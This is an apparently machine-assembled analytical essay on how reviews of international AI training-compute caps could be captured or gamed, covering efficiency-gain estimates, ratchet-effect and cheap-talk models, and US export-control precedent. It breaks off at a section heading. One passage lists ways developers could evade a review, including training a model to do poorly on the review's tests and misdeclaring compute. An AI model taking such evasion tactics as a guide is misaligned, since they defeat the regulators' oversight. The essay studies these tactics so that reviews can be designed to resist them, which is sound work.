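# Capture and Strategic Manipulation of AI Compute-Threshold Reviews

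## What a compute-cap review decides and where it can be manipulated

Developers train an AI model by having computers adjust its internal numbers, step by step, until its outputs improve. This takes a vast amount of simple arithmetic. One floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with fractional parts, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* puts the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, at roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group in Berkeley that wants governments to halt the development of AI far beyond human ability.

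Regulators are interested in training FLOP because more of it has generally produced more capable models, and because a developer can estimate the total before training begins, whereas a model's capabilities become clear only once it exists. Laws and proposals use training FLOP to set reporting thresholds or compute caps. Training above a reporting threshold is lawful but triggers duties such as notification or evaluation; the European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP. A compute cap is a limit that no training run may exceed.

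International compute caps, and the procedures for reviewing them, exist only in drafts. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on "super intelligence" and to open a channel for reporting incidents. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (War on the Rocks, 2026) points out that these arrangements have no enforcement or verification and are not arms control. President Trump has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

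### Why a cap has to come down

A compute cap limits the FLOP used to train a model, but its supporters care about the model's capabilities. The FLOP needed for a given capability falls every year as researchers find better training methods and assemble better data. The algorithmic efficiency gain is the factor by which these improvements reduce it. With a gain of 3x a year, a capability that took 9 × 10^23 FLOP last year takes 3 × 10^23 now.

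Researchers fold this into one quantity, effective compute, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines as training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain. A run of 10^24 FLOP with methods three times as efficient as those of the reference date counts as 3 × 10^24 of effective compute. So a developer who trains exactly at the cap, and breaks no rule, gets a stronger model each year. To hold capability constant, the deciding body has to divide the cap by whatever the methods have gained:

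new cap = old cap ÷ efficiency gain

Changing the cap in this way is recalibration. A threshold review is the procedure in which experts estimate the gain and a deciding body then recalibrates. The arithmetic is trivial. Everything hangs on the divisor, and Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, gives the range of published estimates as 3x to 60x a year. From a starting cap of 10^24 FLOP, the estimates lead to very different places:

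| Efficiency gain per year | Cap after one year | Cap after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | 3.3 × 10^23 | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| 10x | 1.0 × 10^23 | 1.0 × 10^22 |
| 60x | 1.7 × 10^22 | 2.8 × 10^20 |

The top and bottom rows differ 20-fold after one year and 400-fold after two, because the difference compounds. A review that picks the wrong row makes an error that compounds in the same way. If the panel adopts an estimate of 3x a year and the true gain is 10x, a run at the cap has 3.3 times the intended effective compute after one year and 11 times after two. Leaving the cap unchanged is equivalent to adopting an estimate of 1x.

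The choice of row also determines whether anyone can enforce the cap. MIRI calculates that sixteen Nvidia H100 chips would need 730 days to perform 10^24 FLOP. They would reach the cap at the bottom right of the table in about five hours. Barnett expects compute-based governance to become infeasible at some point if efficiency gains continue unabated. A party that dislikes the cap can therefore cite a low estimate of efficiency gains to keep the cap high, or a very high estimate to make capping compute look futile.

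### Why published estimates differ so much

The 3x figure comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues of language models released between 2012 and 2023. The figure covers only pre-training, the first and usually largest phase of training, in which a model learns from a broad range of text. Epoch AI recomputed the estimate with newer data and got an interval of 1.5x to 64x, so wide that the low estimate in the literature does not rule out the high one.

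The 60x figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by Aaron Scher of MIRI. Scher sorted models from 2023 to 2025 by their score on an index of ten benchmarks (standard tests for AI models). At each score level, he drew a line through the models that had set a new low for training compute. The slopes ranged from about 2x a year at one level to about 30,000x at another. Averaging them with weights he chose by judgement gave 57x, which he rounded to 60x, while the median of the same slopes was 16x. Scher's overall best guess is 20x, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

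A single model can swing such results. Epoch AI describes a case in which GPT-5 matched Grok 4 about a month later with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Annualised, that fivefold gain becomes 5^12, or about 240 million times a year, which is implausible, so someone has to decide which data points to exclude. When a critic objected that two compute-hungry models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, were driving Scher's result, he removed both. The weighted average fell to 44x and the median stayed at 16x.

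Part of the spread comes from researchers measuring different things under one name. Catch-up progress is the rate at which the compute needed for an already achieved capability falls. Frontier progress is the improvement in the best models that comes from better methods. Catch-up can be faster because followers know the goal is attainable and can train on the leading model's outputs, a technique called distillation. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) shows how much the two can differ. Over its sample period, efficiency improvements shared across the industry totaled 7.5x and growth in compute explained most of the advance at the frontier, while the compute needed for modest levels of capability fell by factors of up to 8,000.

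Which measure belongs in the formula depends on what the cap is meant to prevent. If the worry is that a run under the cap will reproduce something an older, larger model could already do, catch-up is the right measure, especially since those older models remain available to distil from. If the worry is a capability that no model has yet shown, the frontier rate fits better because there is nothing to catch up with. Proposals for a cap usually address both worries, so even an honest panel could argue for some time about which measure to use.

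Efficiency gains also depend on the size of the training run. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared a modern Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design. By Epoch AI's account of the experiment, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. A review would therefore have to specify the run size at which it measures gains. Gundlach and colleagues also suggest that growth in compute, more than the passage of time, may explain most of the measured progress. If they are right, a cap that froze the size of training runs would itself slow the gains, and historical rates would overstate how far the cap needs to fall. The evidence for this is thin because the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, while the conclusions extend to 10^23.

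The underlying problem is a shortage of data. Companies often do not disclose how much compute they used, benchmarks go out of date, and almost no public figures exist for post-training, the later tuning that now accounts for much of what models can do. Statisticians fill the gaps with assumptions, a common one being that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption alone could make a published growth rate as much as nine times too high, and the Epoch AI author whose paper he was criticizing calls the criticism potentially devastating. The assumption is false, since *Secret Sauce* finds that developers differ by up to 61x in the compute they need for the same capability. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried direct observation and got rates from 2x to 400x a year, with a median near 10x, but called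 the method "quite unreliable". Epoch AI's best guess is also about 10x, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x.

### Two proposals for revising a cap

The most detailed text is MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need advance approval from American and Chinese inspectors and may use only techniques on an approved list. Runs below 10^22 are free of oversight. A separate limit of 10^23 applies to further training of models that predate the agreement.

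All these numbers can change. A Coalition Technical Body, headed by a Director-General, collects the code, data and FLOP estimate for every declared run. It may test the resulting models, and it uses the tests to judge whether the thresholds need revision and then proposes a change. The Executive Council above it has the United States and China as its initial members, and either can veto the change. If the Council cannot reach consensus, nothing changes. In an emergency, where inaction poses a security risk, the Director-General can alter a FLOP threshold at once, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. The Council also convenes a conference every three years to review the whole agreement, and over that period even a 3x annual gain compounds to 27x.

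Scher and colleagues present the consensus rule as a strength because it protects the agreement from short-term pressure to relax thresholds. That would be right for a limit whose effect stayed fixed, but a compute cap loosens as algorithms improve, so a rule that favours keeping the existing number favours a looser limit. If the deciding body fails to agree, the reversion point is last year's cap, even though training methods have since improved. The draft agreement partly addresses this by also banning research into better algorithms. If the ban worked, the efficiency gain from new algorithms would shrink towards 1x and the cap would need little recalibration. But Scher and colleagues allow that some progress may be impossible to stop, and they assume one to two years of unrestricted progress before the agreement takes effect.

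*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a Compute Pause Button, a set of controls on chips and their users that would stop training above a threshold. It suggests regularly convening an expert panel to revise the threshold and giving regulators the power to act fast, as the European Commission can when it updates FLOP thresholds without a full vote of Parliament. Benchmarks would calibrate the threshold, which would move when a model reaches a given score with less compute than the previous best. The paper adds that evaluations are still imprecise enough to require a substantial safety margin, and it leaves open which ones to use. Its discussion of thresholds gives no rule for who sits on the panel. The benchmark trigger resembles Scher's method of drawing lines through record-setting models and is similarly sensitive to odd cases.

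### One review, from data to entry into force

Suppose a cap of 10^24 FLOP has been in force for a year, and methods have become ten times as efficient. A review that fully accounted for this gain would lower the cap to 10^23 FLOP. The review has five steps, and at each one somebody can prevent the full reduction.

The review starts with data from developers, who know their own efficiency best and also know that good results will bring a stricter limit. Economists call the resulting temptation to hide good performance the ratchet effect. A company can keep its best methods out of the runs it declares, or try them only in runs too small to report. It can train a model to do poorly on the tests used in the review. It can also overstate its compute, which looks candid but makes its methods seem less efficient. Suppose last year's best permitted model used 10^24 FLOP, and a developer matches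 it with 10^23 but declares 3 × 10^23. The measured gain is then 3.3x instead of 10x, and the cap falls to 3 × 10^23 instead of 10^23. The MIRI draft provides for access to code and monitoring of chips, which would make a false count harder to sustain but would help less against a method that never appears in a declared run.

Analysts then turn the data into an estimate, which they can bias without lying. They choose the benchmark, the capability level, the models to exclude, the type of average, and whether to measure catch-up or the frontier. An analyst who tries several combinations and reports the one with the lowest gain can defend every choice in it. Good arguments for a low figure are always available. For example, developers do tune models to benchmarks, so some of the measured gain is spurious.

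In the third step, the panel must turn a range into a recommendation. Epoch AI's interval of 2x to 50x translates into a new cap anywhere between 5 × 10^23 and 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Picking a point in that range is a judgement about how much risk to accept, though it can pass for a technical finding. Panel members can also disagree about what a "conservative" choice is, since a statistician may take it to mean claiming no more progress than the data firmly support, which yields a high cap, while a safety engineer takes it to mean assuming the worst, which yields a low one. Whoever appoints the panel can tilt it towards either interpretation, and a member who wants delay can ask for another year of study.

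Governments make the decision. Under the MIRI draft, a single veto can block a change, and the government that holds it need not dispute the science. It can demand an unrelated concession in return for its consent, or simply not act. In a larger body, stopping a change would require a blocking coalition, a group of members with enough votes under the voting rule to prevent it. Governments can also put pressure on the earlier steps, because the Executive Council appoints the Director-General for four years, may renew the term once, and can recall the Director-General at any time. A Director-General who wants a second term has reason to hesitate before proposing a cut that a Council member will dislike.

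After a cut to the cap is adopted, its transition period, exemptions and counting rules can undo much of it. If effective compute at a fixed cap grows 10x a year, it grows about threefold during a six-month transition, and developers can rush large runs through before the cut takes effect. The MIRI draft lets the Technical Body authorise runs above the prohibition threshold for purposes such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles, subject to veto. A generous reading of such an exemption would loosen the cap without changing the number. A change in how regulators count FLOP would also do this, and MIRI admits that technical ambiguities remain there.

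### Capture, honest disagreement and expertise

Regulatory capture occurs when regulated parties act to steer a rule or regulator away from the public interest and towards their own. Information capture, the variety most relevant to the first two steps, occurs when they do this by controlling the technical information on which the regulator depends. Because capture requires such an act, a cap that ends up too high because everyone misjudged the gain is a harmful mistake but does not count as capture.

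A loose cap is therefore weak evidence of capture on its own. To call a review captured, one has to identify something a regulated party did, such as withholding results, paying an adviser or lobbying a delegation, and show that the cap would probably have been lower without it. The second step is hard when honest estimates vary this widely. Scher's median of 16x and average of 57x rest on the same public data, but they would lower a cap of 10^24 FLOP to about 6 × 10^22 and 1.8 × 10^22 respectively. An industry expert could reasonably prefer the median. It would count against that expert to choose the median this year because it is lower and the average next year for the same reason. Such switching is visible if the panel fixes its method before it sees the data.

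Industry researchers can legitimately take part in a review as long as they provide evidence that others can check and do not decide the result themselves. Their participation alone is not capture. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have on the order of 5,000 researchers. These researchers hold much of the existing knowledge about efficiency at the largest scales. Because efficiency differs by up to 61x between developers, a panel that excluded them would be making its estimates without much of the relevant evidence.

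The United States and China would sit on the Council as regulators while hosting most of the companies that the cap restrains. If either cast a veto to protect a domestic developer, outsiders would struggle to tell whether it was responding to the company's lobbying or to its own view of its security. Manipulation can also aim for a stricter cap. A state whose developers have fallen behind might push a high estimate to bind a rival, and MIRI, which published the highest headline figure, campaigns for a halt. Neither case is capture under the definition, and an interest in the answer does not make an estimate wrong, but a review would need to check these figures as rigorously as a company's.

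Barnett lists AI company influence among the ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and considers it reversible. He rates continued algorithmic progress and the development of catastrophically dangerous models as almost impossible to reverse. A government can replace a captured panel, but it cannot recall a method that has spread or prove to a rival that it has deleted every copy of a model.

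No one has yet observed a review of a compute cap, so all the evidence on how such a review might go wrong is indirect. Formal models show which incentives follow from stated assumptions, but not how strong those incentives are in practice. The United States has revised computing thresholds many times, but those thresholds governed exports, not training. Statistical studies can compare experts with and without industry ties, but mostly in fields far from AI. Known cases of concealed technical progress include only those that were discovered, so they are little help in estimating how common concealment is. Treaty bodies leave good records of who blocked what, but poorer records of why. The closest evidence in subject is how current AI rules were made, but those rules mostly set reporting thresholds, and a company has far less reason to fight a reporting requirement than a prohibition.

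## What formal models predict about hidden progress and biased advice

Soviet factory managers faced the same problem as the developer. *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* (Bhaskar) traces the ratchet effect to early studies of Soviet planning, in which factories that met their plan got higher targets for later years. Economists have since modeled this problem, as well as the related problems of expert advice and of officials who keep findings quiet. None of these models is about AI. They predict what a self-interested party would do under stated assumptions, and the main difficulty is judging which assumptions carry over to a compute cap.

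### Why good results bring harder targets

Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, took the rule for setting targets as given and asked how a firm should respond when good results bring a reward now but a higher target later. Suppose a firm earns a bonus for output above its target, and next year's target equals this year's output. Producing one more unit today earns one unit of bonus but reduces next year's bonus by one unit. At an interest rate of 10%, next year's loss is worth 0.91 today, so the firm keeps only 9% of the bonus. If the target moves only halfway towards the latest output each year, the firm keeps about 17%, because part of the smaller target increase carries over into later years.

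Real planners rewrite their rules when they learn something. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, published in 1985, built this into a model with two periods. A firm has either high or low productivity, and only the firm knows which. The planner offers a payment scheme, sees what the firm produces, and then offers a new scheme. A productive firm that produces as much as it profitably can gives itself away, and the planner sets the second scheme so that the firm earns no surplus at all. If it copies the output of an unproductive firm, it loses some profit now. But it keeps a surplus later, because the planner has to pay enough to keep an unproductive firm in business. The firm therefore hides its productivity when

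profit given up now < discount factor × surplus kept later

The surplus on the right is largest when the planner is convinced that the firm is unproductive, so hiding is most profitable when the planner expects productive firms to be honest. For intermediate values, the firm randomises between hiding and revealing. Under fairly mild conditions, the planner's best response is to pay a higher bonus in the first period than it otherwise would, which makes hiding more expensive.

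*The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (Laffont and Tirole, 1985; published 1988) reached a more pessimistic result. In its model, efficiency can take any value in a range, and the regulator sees a firm's costs but cannot tell how much of a low cost comes from efficiency and how much from effort. Laffont and Tirole proved that no first-period contract leads every type of firm to reveal its efficiency. A firm that imitates a slightly less efficient one gives up some reward but saves almost as much in effort, if it is near its optimum. It then gains more in the second period because the regulator underestimates its efficiency, so some understatement is always worthwhile. When the regulator is already fairly sure how efficient firms are, separating them is hardly worth the expense, and its best simple contract sets one cost target for all firms.

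Both results depend on the regulator's inability to bind itself. Laffont and Tirole show that a regulator that could commit would offer the same contract twice, ignoring what it had learned, and the ratchet effect would disappear. They doubt that such commitment is realistic because one administration cannot bind the next. Freixas and colleagues add that long-term plans are costly to write and that planners keep getting new information they will want to use.

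A treaty could fix a schedule in advance, for example a tenfold cut in the cap every year, whatever developers report. Nobody would then gain from hiding progress. But if the true gain were 3x a year, the cap would be 3.3 times too tight after one year, and if it were 20x, the cap would be twice too loose. Governments would see this and want to change the schedule, which would bring back the incentive to hide progress. Reviews are useful because they respond to information, but this also gives developers a reason to withhold it.

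### A state that reports 3x when its gain is 10x

Suppose a state's developers become 10x more efficient each year, but the state reports 3x, and the deciding body divides the cap by the reported figure at each annual review. After three reviews, a cap that started at 10^24 FLOP falls to 3.7 × 10^22, when it should have fallen to 10^21. A training run at the cap then has 37 times the intended effective compute, up from 3.3 times after the first review.

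The example assumes that the deciding body believes the report. Roland (1990) criticised earlier models of Soviet planning for a similar assumption, that planners adjust mechanically to past results, and compared such planners with ones who form rational expectations. A rational review body would realise that a state with a gain of 10x has an incentive to report 3x, and would give the report little weight. It would still not know the true gain, and its error would depend on its other evidence, which is thin (see section 1). The figure of 37 is therefore best read as the damage when nobody questions the report.

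The example also leaves out what a developer loses by hiding progress, which depends on whether the body reads reports or observes performance. The table covers a developer that has just become ten times as efficient and makes no further progress for a year. It gives the effective compute of the developer's runs at the cap, as a multiple of the intended level, before and after one review.

| Developer's choice | Before the review | After the review |
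|---|---|---|
| Uses the full gain and shows it | 10 | 1 |
| Uses only a 3x gain until the review | 3 | 3.3 |
| Uses the full gain but reports 3x | 10 | 3.3 |

If the body measures performance, the developer can hide the gain only by not using it, as in the middle row. It gives up a factor of 3.3 in effective compute before the review and gets the same factor back afterwards. A developer that values every doubling of effective compute equally would be indifferent between hiding the gain and using it, and any impatience would lead it to use its methods straight away. In this case the ratchet effect removes most of the reward for showing progress without creating a strong reason to hide it.

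Infrequent reviews change that, because if the next cap will last three years, one year of restraint brings three years of looser limits. A developer that cares mainly about one decisive future model would also choose to wait. The bottom row is far worse for the regulator, since the developer gives up nothing. The 37-fold figure belongs to that row, because a state that really held back its methods in every run for three years would have kept its models at the intended level throughout, while building up a large reserve of unused techniques.

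The Laffont and Tirole result suggests a smaller distortion than a threefold lie. A developer can put slightly less work into tuning the runs it declares, which saves its researchers' time and gets it a slightly looser cap. Reporting 9x instead of 10x for three years leaves effective compute 37% above the intended level. Inspectors would find this under-tuning much harder to prove than a false count, but it would do far less harm.

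### What a panel can learn from an industry expert

Distorting an expert's advice is easier than distorting a training run. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an adviser who knows a number that a decision-maker does not. The adviser can send any message without direct penalty, which economists call cheap talk, and the decision-maker then acts. In the standard version, the adviser wants a somewhat higher action than the decision-maker would choose with the same knowledge, and both know this.

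The decision-maker cannot believe exact reports in this setting. If the decision-maker took them at face value, the adviser would exaggerate, the decision-maker would learn to correct for it, and the adviser would exaggerate more. The adviser can therefore credibly report only which of several ranges contains the number, and the ranges get wider in the direction of the bias.

Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, from a course at MIT, works through a case with numbers. The unknown is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, both parties' losses grow with the square of the distance from their preferred action, and the two preferred actions differ by a bias b. At the boundary between two ranges the adviser must be indifferent between naming one and naming the other. This makes each range 4b longer than the one before. If the shortest has length w, then N ranges fill the whole interval when

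Nw + 2N(N−1)b = 1

Since w must be positive, N ranges are possible only if 2N(N−1)b is less than 1. With a bias of 0.05, this expression equals 0.6 for three ranges and 1.2 for four, so the adviser can send at most three distinguishable messages. With a bias of 0.25, it equals 1 for two ranges, so only one range is possible and the adviser's message conveys no information.

To see what this means for a cap, take Epoch AI's interval of 2x to 50x and, purely for illustration, treat all values as equally likely on a logarithmic scale. An industry expert wants a low estimate, so 0 on the scale stands for 50x and 1 for 2x. A bias of 0.05 then describes an expert who would like the cap about 17% higher than the panel would set it. These are the three things such an expert can credibly convey:

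| Range the expert conveys | Estimate the panel should use |
|---|---|
| 33x to 50x | 40x |
| 11x to 33x | 19x |
| 2x to 11x | 4.7x |

Gains of 3x and 10x fall in the same range, so this expert cannot help the panel tell them apart, even if he knows the answer. If the true gain is 10x, the panel uses 4.7x and sets the cap 2.1 times too high. High estimates are more precise because they go against the expert's interest. A bias of 0.25 on this scale means wanting a cap 2.2 times as high as the panel would choose, which is not extreme for someone whose employer is racing to build the best model. An expert with that bias is useless to the panel as a source of estimates that it can't check.

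A mildly biased expert is still worth consulting. In this example, the three messages reduce the panel's typical error from a factor of about 2.5 to about 1.5. The panel knows the expert's bias and corrects for it, so it is not misled on average. Vagueness hurts the expert as well as the panel, and Wolitzky notes that both prefer the outcome with more information. An honest industry expert therefore has a reason to welcome rules that make his estimates checkable. The advice can also fail if the panel has decided to ignore the expert, because he then has no reason to say anything useful.

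The panel can learn more from its experts by asking them for comparisons. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods who cares only about making a sale. The seller has nothing to gain by naming the wrong good as the better one, so the buyer can believe the comparison, and the chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The panel could similarly ask which of two benchmarks developers have tuned their models to more heavily, as long as neither answer predictably raises the cap.

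The regulator could also question two experts separately and threaten to act on the worst-case assumption if they disagree. If both would strongly dislike that result, neither can do better than tell the truth. The threat fails if one expert wants a very tight cap, since that expert can get one by disagreeing. Carrying out the threat would also punish honest experts, whose estimates of efficiency gains already differ widely.

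Evidence that the panel can check changes the problem more fundamentally. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes cheap talk from models in which people can withhold evidence but cannot lie. In the latter models, if the panel knows that every developer keeps training logs, developers with small gains will want to show theirs, and the panel can infer that a developer who refuses has a large gain to hide. This inference fails when a developer can plausibly claim that it never ran the relevant experiment. Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, studied a model in which the adviser sends both a cheap-talk message and one that is costly to falsify. A signed return with penalties for false figures would be a message of the second kind.

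### Officials who keep findings quiet

The review body's staff may know more than the governments that decide. Laffont and Tirole's 1991 article *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* models this problem with a legislature, an agency and a regulated firm. The agency sometimes finds proof that the firm is efficient, which it can hide but not forge. An efficient firm earns a surplus only while the legislature doesn't know it is efficient, so it is willing to offer the agency anything up to that surplus to stay silent. The offer could be an illegal bribe or something less direct, such as a well-paid job later.

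The legislature can respond by making reporting worth more to the agency than silence. The reward needed depends on the firm's stake and on how much each dollar it spends on favours is worth to officials. If a looser cap is worth $100 million to a developer, and each dollar it spends on favours is worth ten cents to officials, the reward would have to exceed $10 million, which no international body would pay its analysts. The alternative is to reduce the stake, for instance by changing the cap more often and in smaller steps, so that suppressing any single finding is worth little.

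The 1991 model also implies that a developer can pay the agency to hide a finding, but a campaign group cannot pay it for a higher estimate than the evidence supports, because the agency has no way to produce the missing proof. This only partly fits a threshold review, where analysts can push an estimate up or down through their analytical choices, without forging or hiding evidence. The model fits best where the evidence is a discrete fact, such as an inspector's discovery that a developer has a much better method than it declared.

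### When an efficient developer wants a tighter cap

Environmental economists applied the ratchet effect to technical standards early on. Freixas and colleagues cite a 1982 draft by Dennis Yao on car emissions, in which the regulator cannot commit to future standards and manufacturers plan accordingly. In the 1988 article that followed, car makers can hold back innovation to influence the standard. A cap on training FLOP is also a technical standard, and it gives AI developers the same incentive, because the regulator may not lower the cap if every developer can show that current methods cannot meet a lower one.

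But a standard also applies to a firm's rivals. Steven Puller's 2006 paper, *The Strategic Use of Innovation to Influence Regulatory Standards*, considers an industry with several competing firms, where one may innovate to bring about a stricter standard that raises its rivals' costs more than its own. Whether a developer would do this under a compute cap depends on what limits its own training runs.

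In a simple example, Developer A is five times as efficient as Developer B but can afford runs of only 10^23 FLOP, while B can afford 10^24. Under a cap of 10^24, A's best model has half the effective compute of B's. If the cap falls to 10^23, A loses nothing and B loses nine-tenths of its compute, so A ends up five times ahead. A would gladly give the panel evidence of its efficiency to get the lower cap. It would resist any further cut, because both developers would lose the same proportion of their compute and A's lead would stay at five to one.

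A might accept some loss if the cut would drive B out of the market. Suppose customers will pay only for models with at least 3 × 10^23 of effective compute, on a scale where B's efficiency is 1. Any cap between 6 × 10^22 and 3 × 10^23 leaves A as the only supplier. In a related result, Freixas and colleagues found that a planner in the regulator's position may do best by setting terms on which only the productive firm operates at first, since that firm then has more to lose by posing as an unproductive one.

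A developer that is efficient and has many chips has less reason to want the cap cut. If it and its rivals all train at the cap, a cut leaves their relative positions unchanged. It may lose ground if its methods, like the Transformer that Gundlach and colleagues tested, have their biggest advantage in large runs. Under the MIRI draft, a developer would also have to let inspectors from other countries see its code to prove an efficiency gain, and it would hesitate to give away a fivefold advantage for a change in the cap.

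### What works against concealment

Competition for customers should make gains hard to hide. A developer can explain a better model by claiming that it used more compute than it did, but not if the claim would put it over a binding cap. If its model is clearly better than last year's and both used the maximum FLOP, something other than training compute must explain the difference. The developer could point to post-training or to extra computation at the time of use. The panel would question those claims but find them hard to refute while public data on post-training are so scarce.

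Researchers also want recognition and better job offers. In an experiment, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, found substantial ratchet effects when workers had no alternative employer, but competition in the labour market nearly eliminated them. Roland and Sekkat, in *Market Socialism and the Managerial Labour Market*, argue similarly that a large enough private sector gives managers of state enterprises a reason to build a reputation for ability. Laffont and Tirole point out that an agent in a model with a competitive market tries to prove that he is efficient, while the agent in their own model may try to prove that he is not.

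These results apply more to individual researchers than to developers, because a researcher can take a good reputation to another company, while a developer under an international cap cannot move to a more generous regulator. The MIRI draft's ban on algorithm research would also reduce demand for researchers with good reputations, since it would be illegal for them to practise the skills they are known for.

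Secrets also leak, and the risk grows with the number of people who know them. Suppose each person who knows about a method has a 0.5% chance of revealing it in a given year, independently of the others. If 200 people know, the chance of at least one leak is 63% in a year and 95% over three years. If 20 people know, it is about 10% and 26%. A method that an entire company uses is therefore unlikely to stay secret for long, but a small team inside a state programme might keep one secret, and a state can punish leakers more harshly than a company can. Historical cases are needed to show how often developers and states have kept technology from regulators.

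Foreign intelligence services would be looking for exactly such methods, but it is less certain that they would report what they found. Disclosure could expose the source, and quietly copying the method may be more useful. Rival developers have a similar conflict. If a developer exposes a competitor's hidden gain and the body cuts the cap by a factor of 3.3, both lose the same proportion of their compute. The developer that exposed the gain has then made its own models worse without catching up, unless the competitor also faces a penalty or the exposing developer is short of compute, like Developer A. A common cap thus gives developers a shared interest in low estimates. A government that fears what its rival's models could do has the clearest reason to speak up.

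How much a developer gains by hiding progress depends on how the panel combines evidence from several developers. IESE Insight, a business school publication, describes research which found that targets based on comparable peers help avoid the ratchet effect, because employees then gain less from holding back. Suppose five developers each have a gain of 10x, but one shows only 3x. If the panel takes the geometric mean, it gets 7.9x, and the cap is 1.3 times too high, compared with 3.3 times if the cheat were the only developer. If the panel uses the highest gain that anyone demonstrates, the cheat gets no benefit, and hiding works only if all five do it. The drawback is that one freak result or exaggerated claim then sets the cap for everyone.

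Real managers do not always behave as the models predict. *The Ratchet Effect*, a study of annual surveys of managers from 2011 to 2019, found strong evidence that firms raise targets after good performance. But managers who performed well found their next targets easier to meet, so the study rejected the ratchet effect as an explanation of their behaviour. The finding was stronger where long-term commitments were more credible and where successful managers had more private information about future performance. Apparently employers often let good performers keep some of the benefit. A review body could do the same by counting only part of a demonstrated gain, but effective compute at the cap would then grow every year by the part it did not count.

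### Where a compute treaty departs from the models

The regulators in these models can pay bonuses for information, and the main remedy for the ratchet effect is a bigger bonus early on. A treaty body of the kind MIRI describes can approve or refuse training runs but has no budget for rewarding developers that disclose gains. It could offer them something else, such as priority approval. Without a substitute, developers would have more reason to conceal gains under a treaty than in the models.

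The models also assume that the firm's productivity is constant and private, whereas AI methods improve continually and spread between developers. Their spread weakens the ratchet effect, because a developer can no longer lower the estimate by hiding a method once competitors have discovered it for themselves. Concealment may therefore work for months rather than years. Continual improvement strengthens the effect, because developers always have new gains to hide and the panel never finishes learning how efficient they are.

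The cheap-talk results assume that the decision-maker knows the adviser's bias and consults the adviser only once. In a real review, the panel may not know how strongly an expert cares about the cap, or which future employer he has in mind. But an expert who returns every year has a reputation to protect if later evidence can show that his earlier estimates were wrong. The three-range calculation above is therefore a warning about how quickly bias destroys precision, but its specific figures would not apply to a real review.

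These models differ most from a treaty in having a single regulator who wants the truth. The governments on MIRI's Executive Council would have their own developers to protect, and a government that learns one of them has hidden a gain may prefer to keep it hidden. In Laffont and Tirole's model, a firm that quits receives nothing. A state that withdraws from a treaty keeps its chips, researchers and methods, and its departure could end the cap for everyone else. A review body that catches a major power reporting a gain of 3x instead of 10x therefore has to consider whether enforcing the right cap would drive that state out and end the cap.

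## How the United States revised its export thresholds for computers and AI chips

In the 1990s, American computer makers needed a licence to sell powerful computers to countries such as China, India and Russia. The government raised the performance level that triggered this requirement as faster machines became common, so the companies wanted regulators to believe that technology was advancing quickly. A developer under a compute cap would want regulators to believe that it was advancing slowly. In other respects, the American procedure is the closest precedent for a threshold review, because officials had to update a numerical limit as technology advanced, and the companies they regulated knew the most about those advances.

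Between 1993 and January 2002, presidents revised the threshold seven times and raised it nearly a thousandfold, according to *Export Controls* (2002), a report by Congress's audit office, the General Accounting Office (GAO). From 1998, GAO examined successive revisions, and its reports record the evidence officials used, the evidence they left out and the replies of the departments involved.

### The measure and the legal test

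The threshold was a speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Officials calculated a machine's speed from its design, without testing how fast it ran real programs. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) rates a personal computer with a 350-megahertz Pentium II chip at about 408 MTOPS. A threshold of 2,000 MTOPS equaled the combined speed of about five such computers, and a threshold of 190,000 MTOPS equaled that of about 465.

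From 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers by risk. Most of the argument concerned tier 3, which included China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel. Johnson (2000), in *Export Controls*, testimony to the Senate on behalf of GAO, gives the levels for February 2000, and GAO's reports supply the rest:

| Announced | Licence threshold for military buyers (MTOPS) | Licence threshold for civilian buyers (MTOPS) |
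|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

After the 1996 revision, exporters shipped computers to China and Russia without licences, and 17 of them went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. Congress, worried about such sales, wrote new conditions into the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 1998. Whenever a president changed the threshold, he now had to send Congress a report that would at least:

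- address how far computers between the old and new thresholds were available from other countries;
- address all potential military uses of computers in that range;
- assess how those uses would affect U.S. national security.

The Act also made exporters notify the Commerce Department before they sold machines above a separate, lower level, and gave officials ten days to object. A change to that level took effect only after six months, so that Congress could study it. But the president did not need anyone's approval for his report, so the new threshold applied even if the report was inadequate.

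### The study behind the 1996 revision

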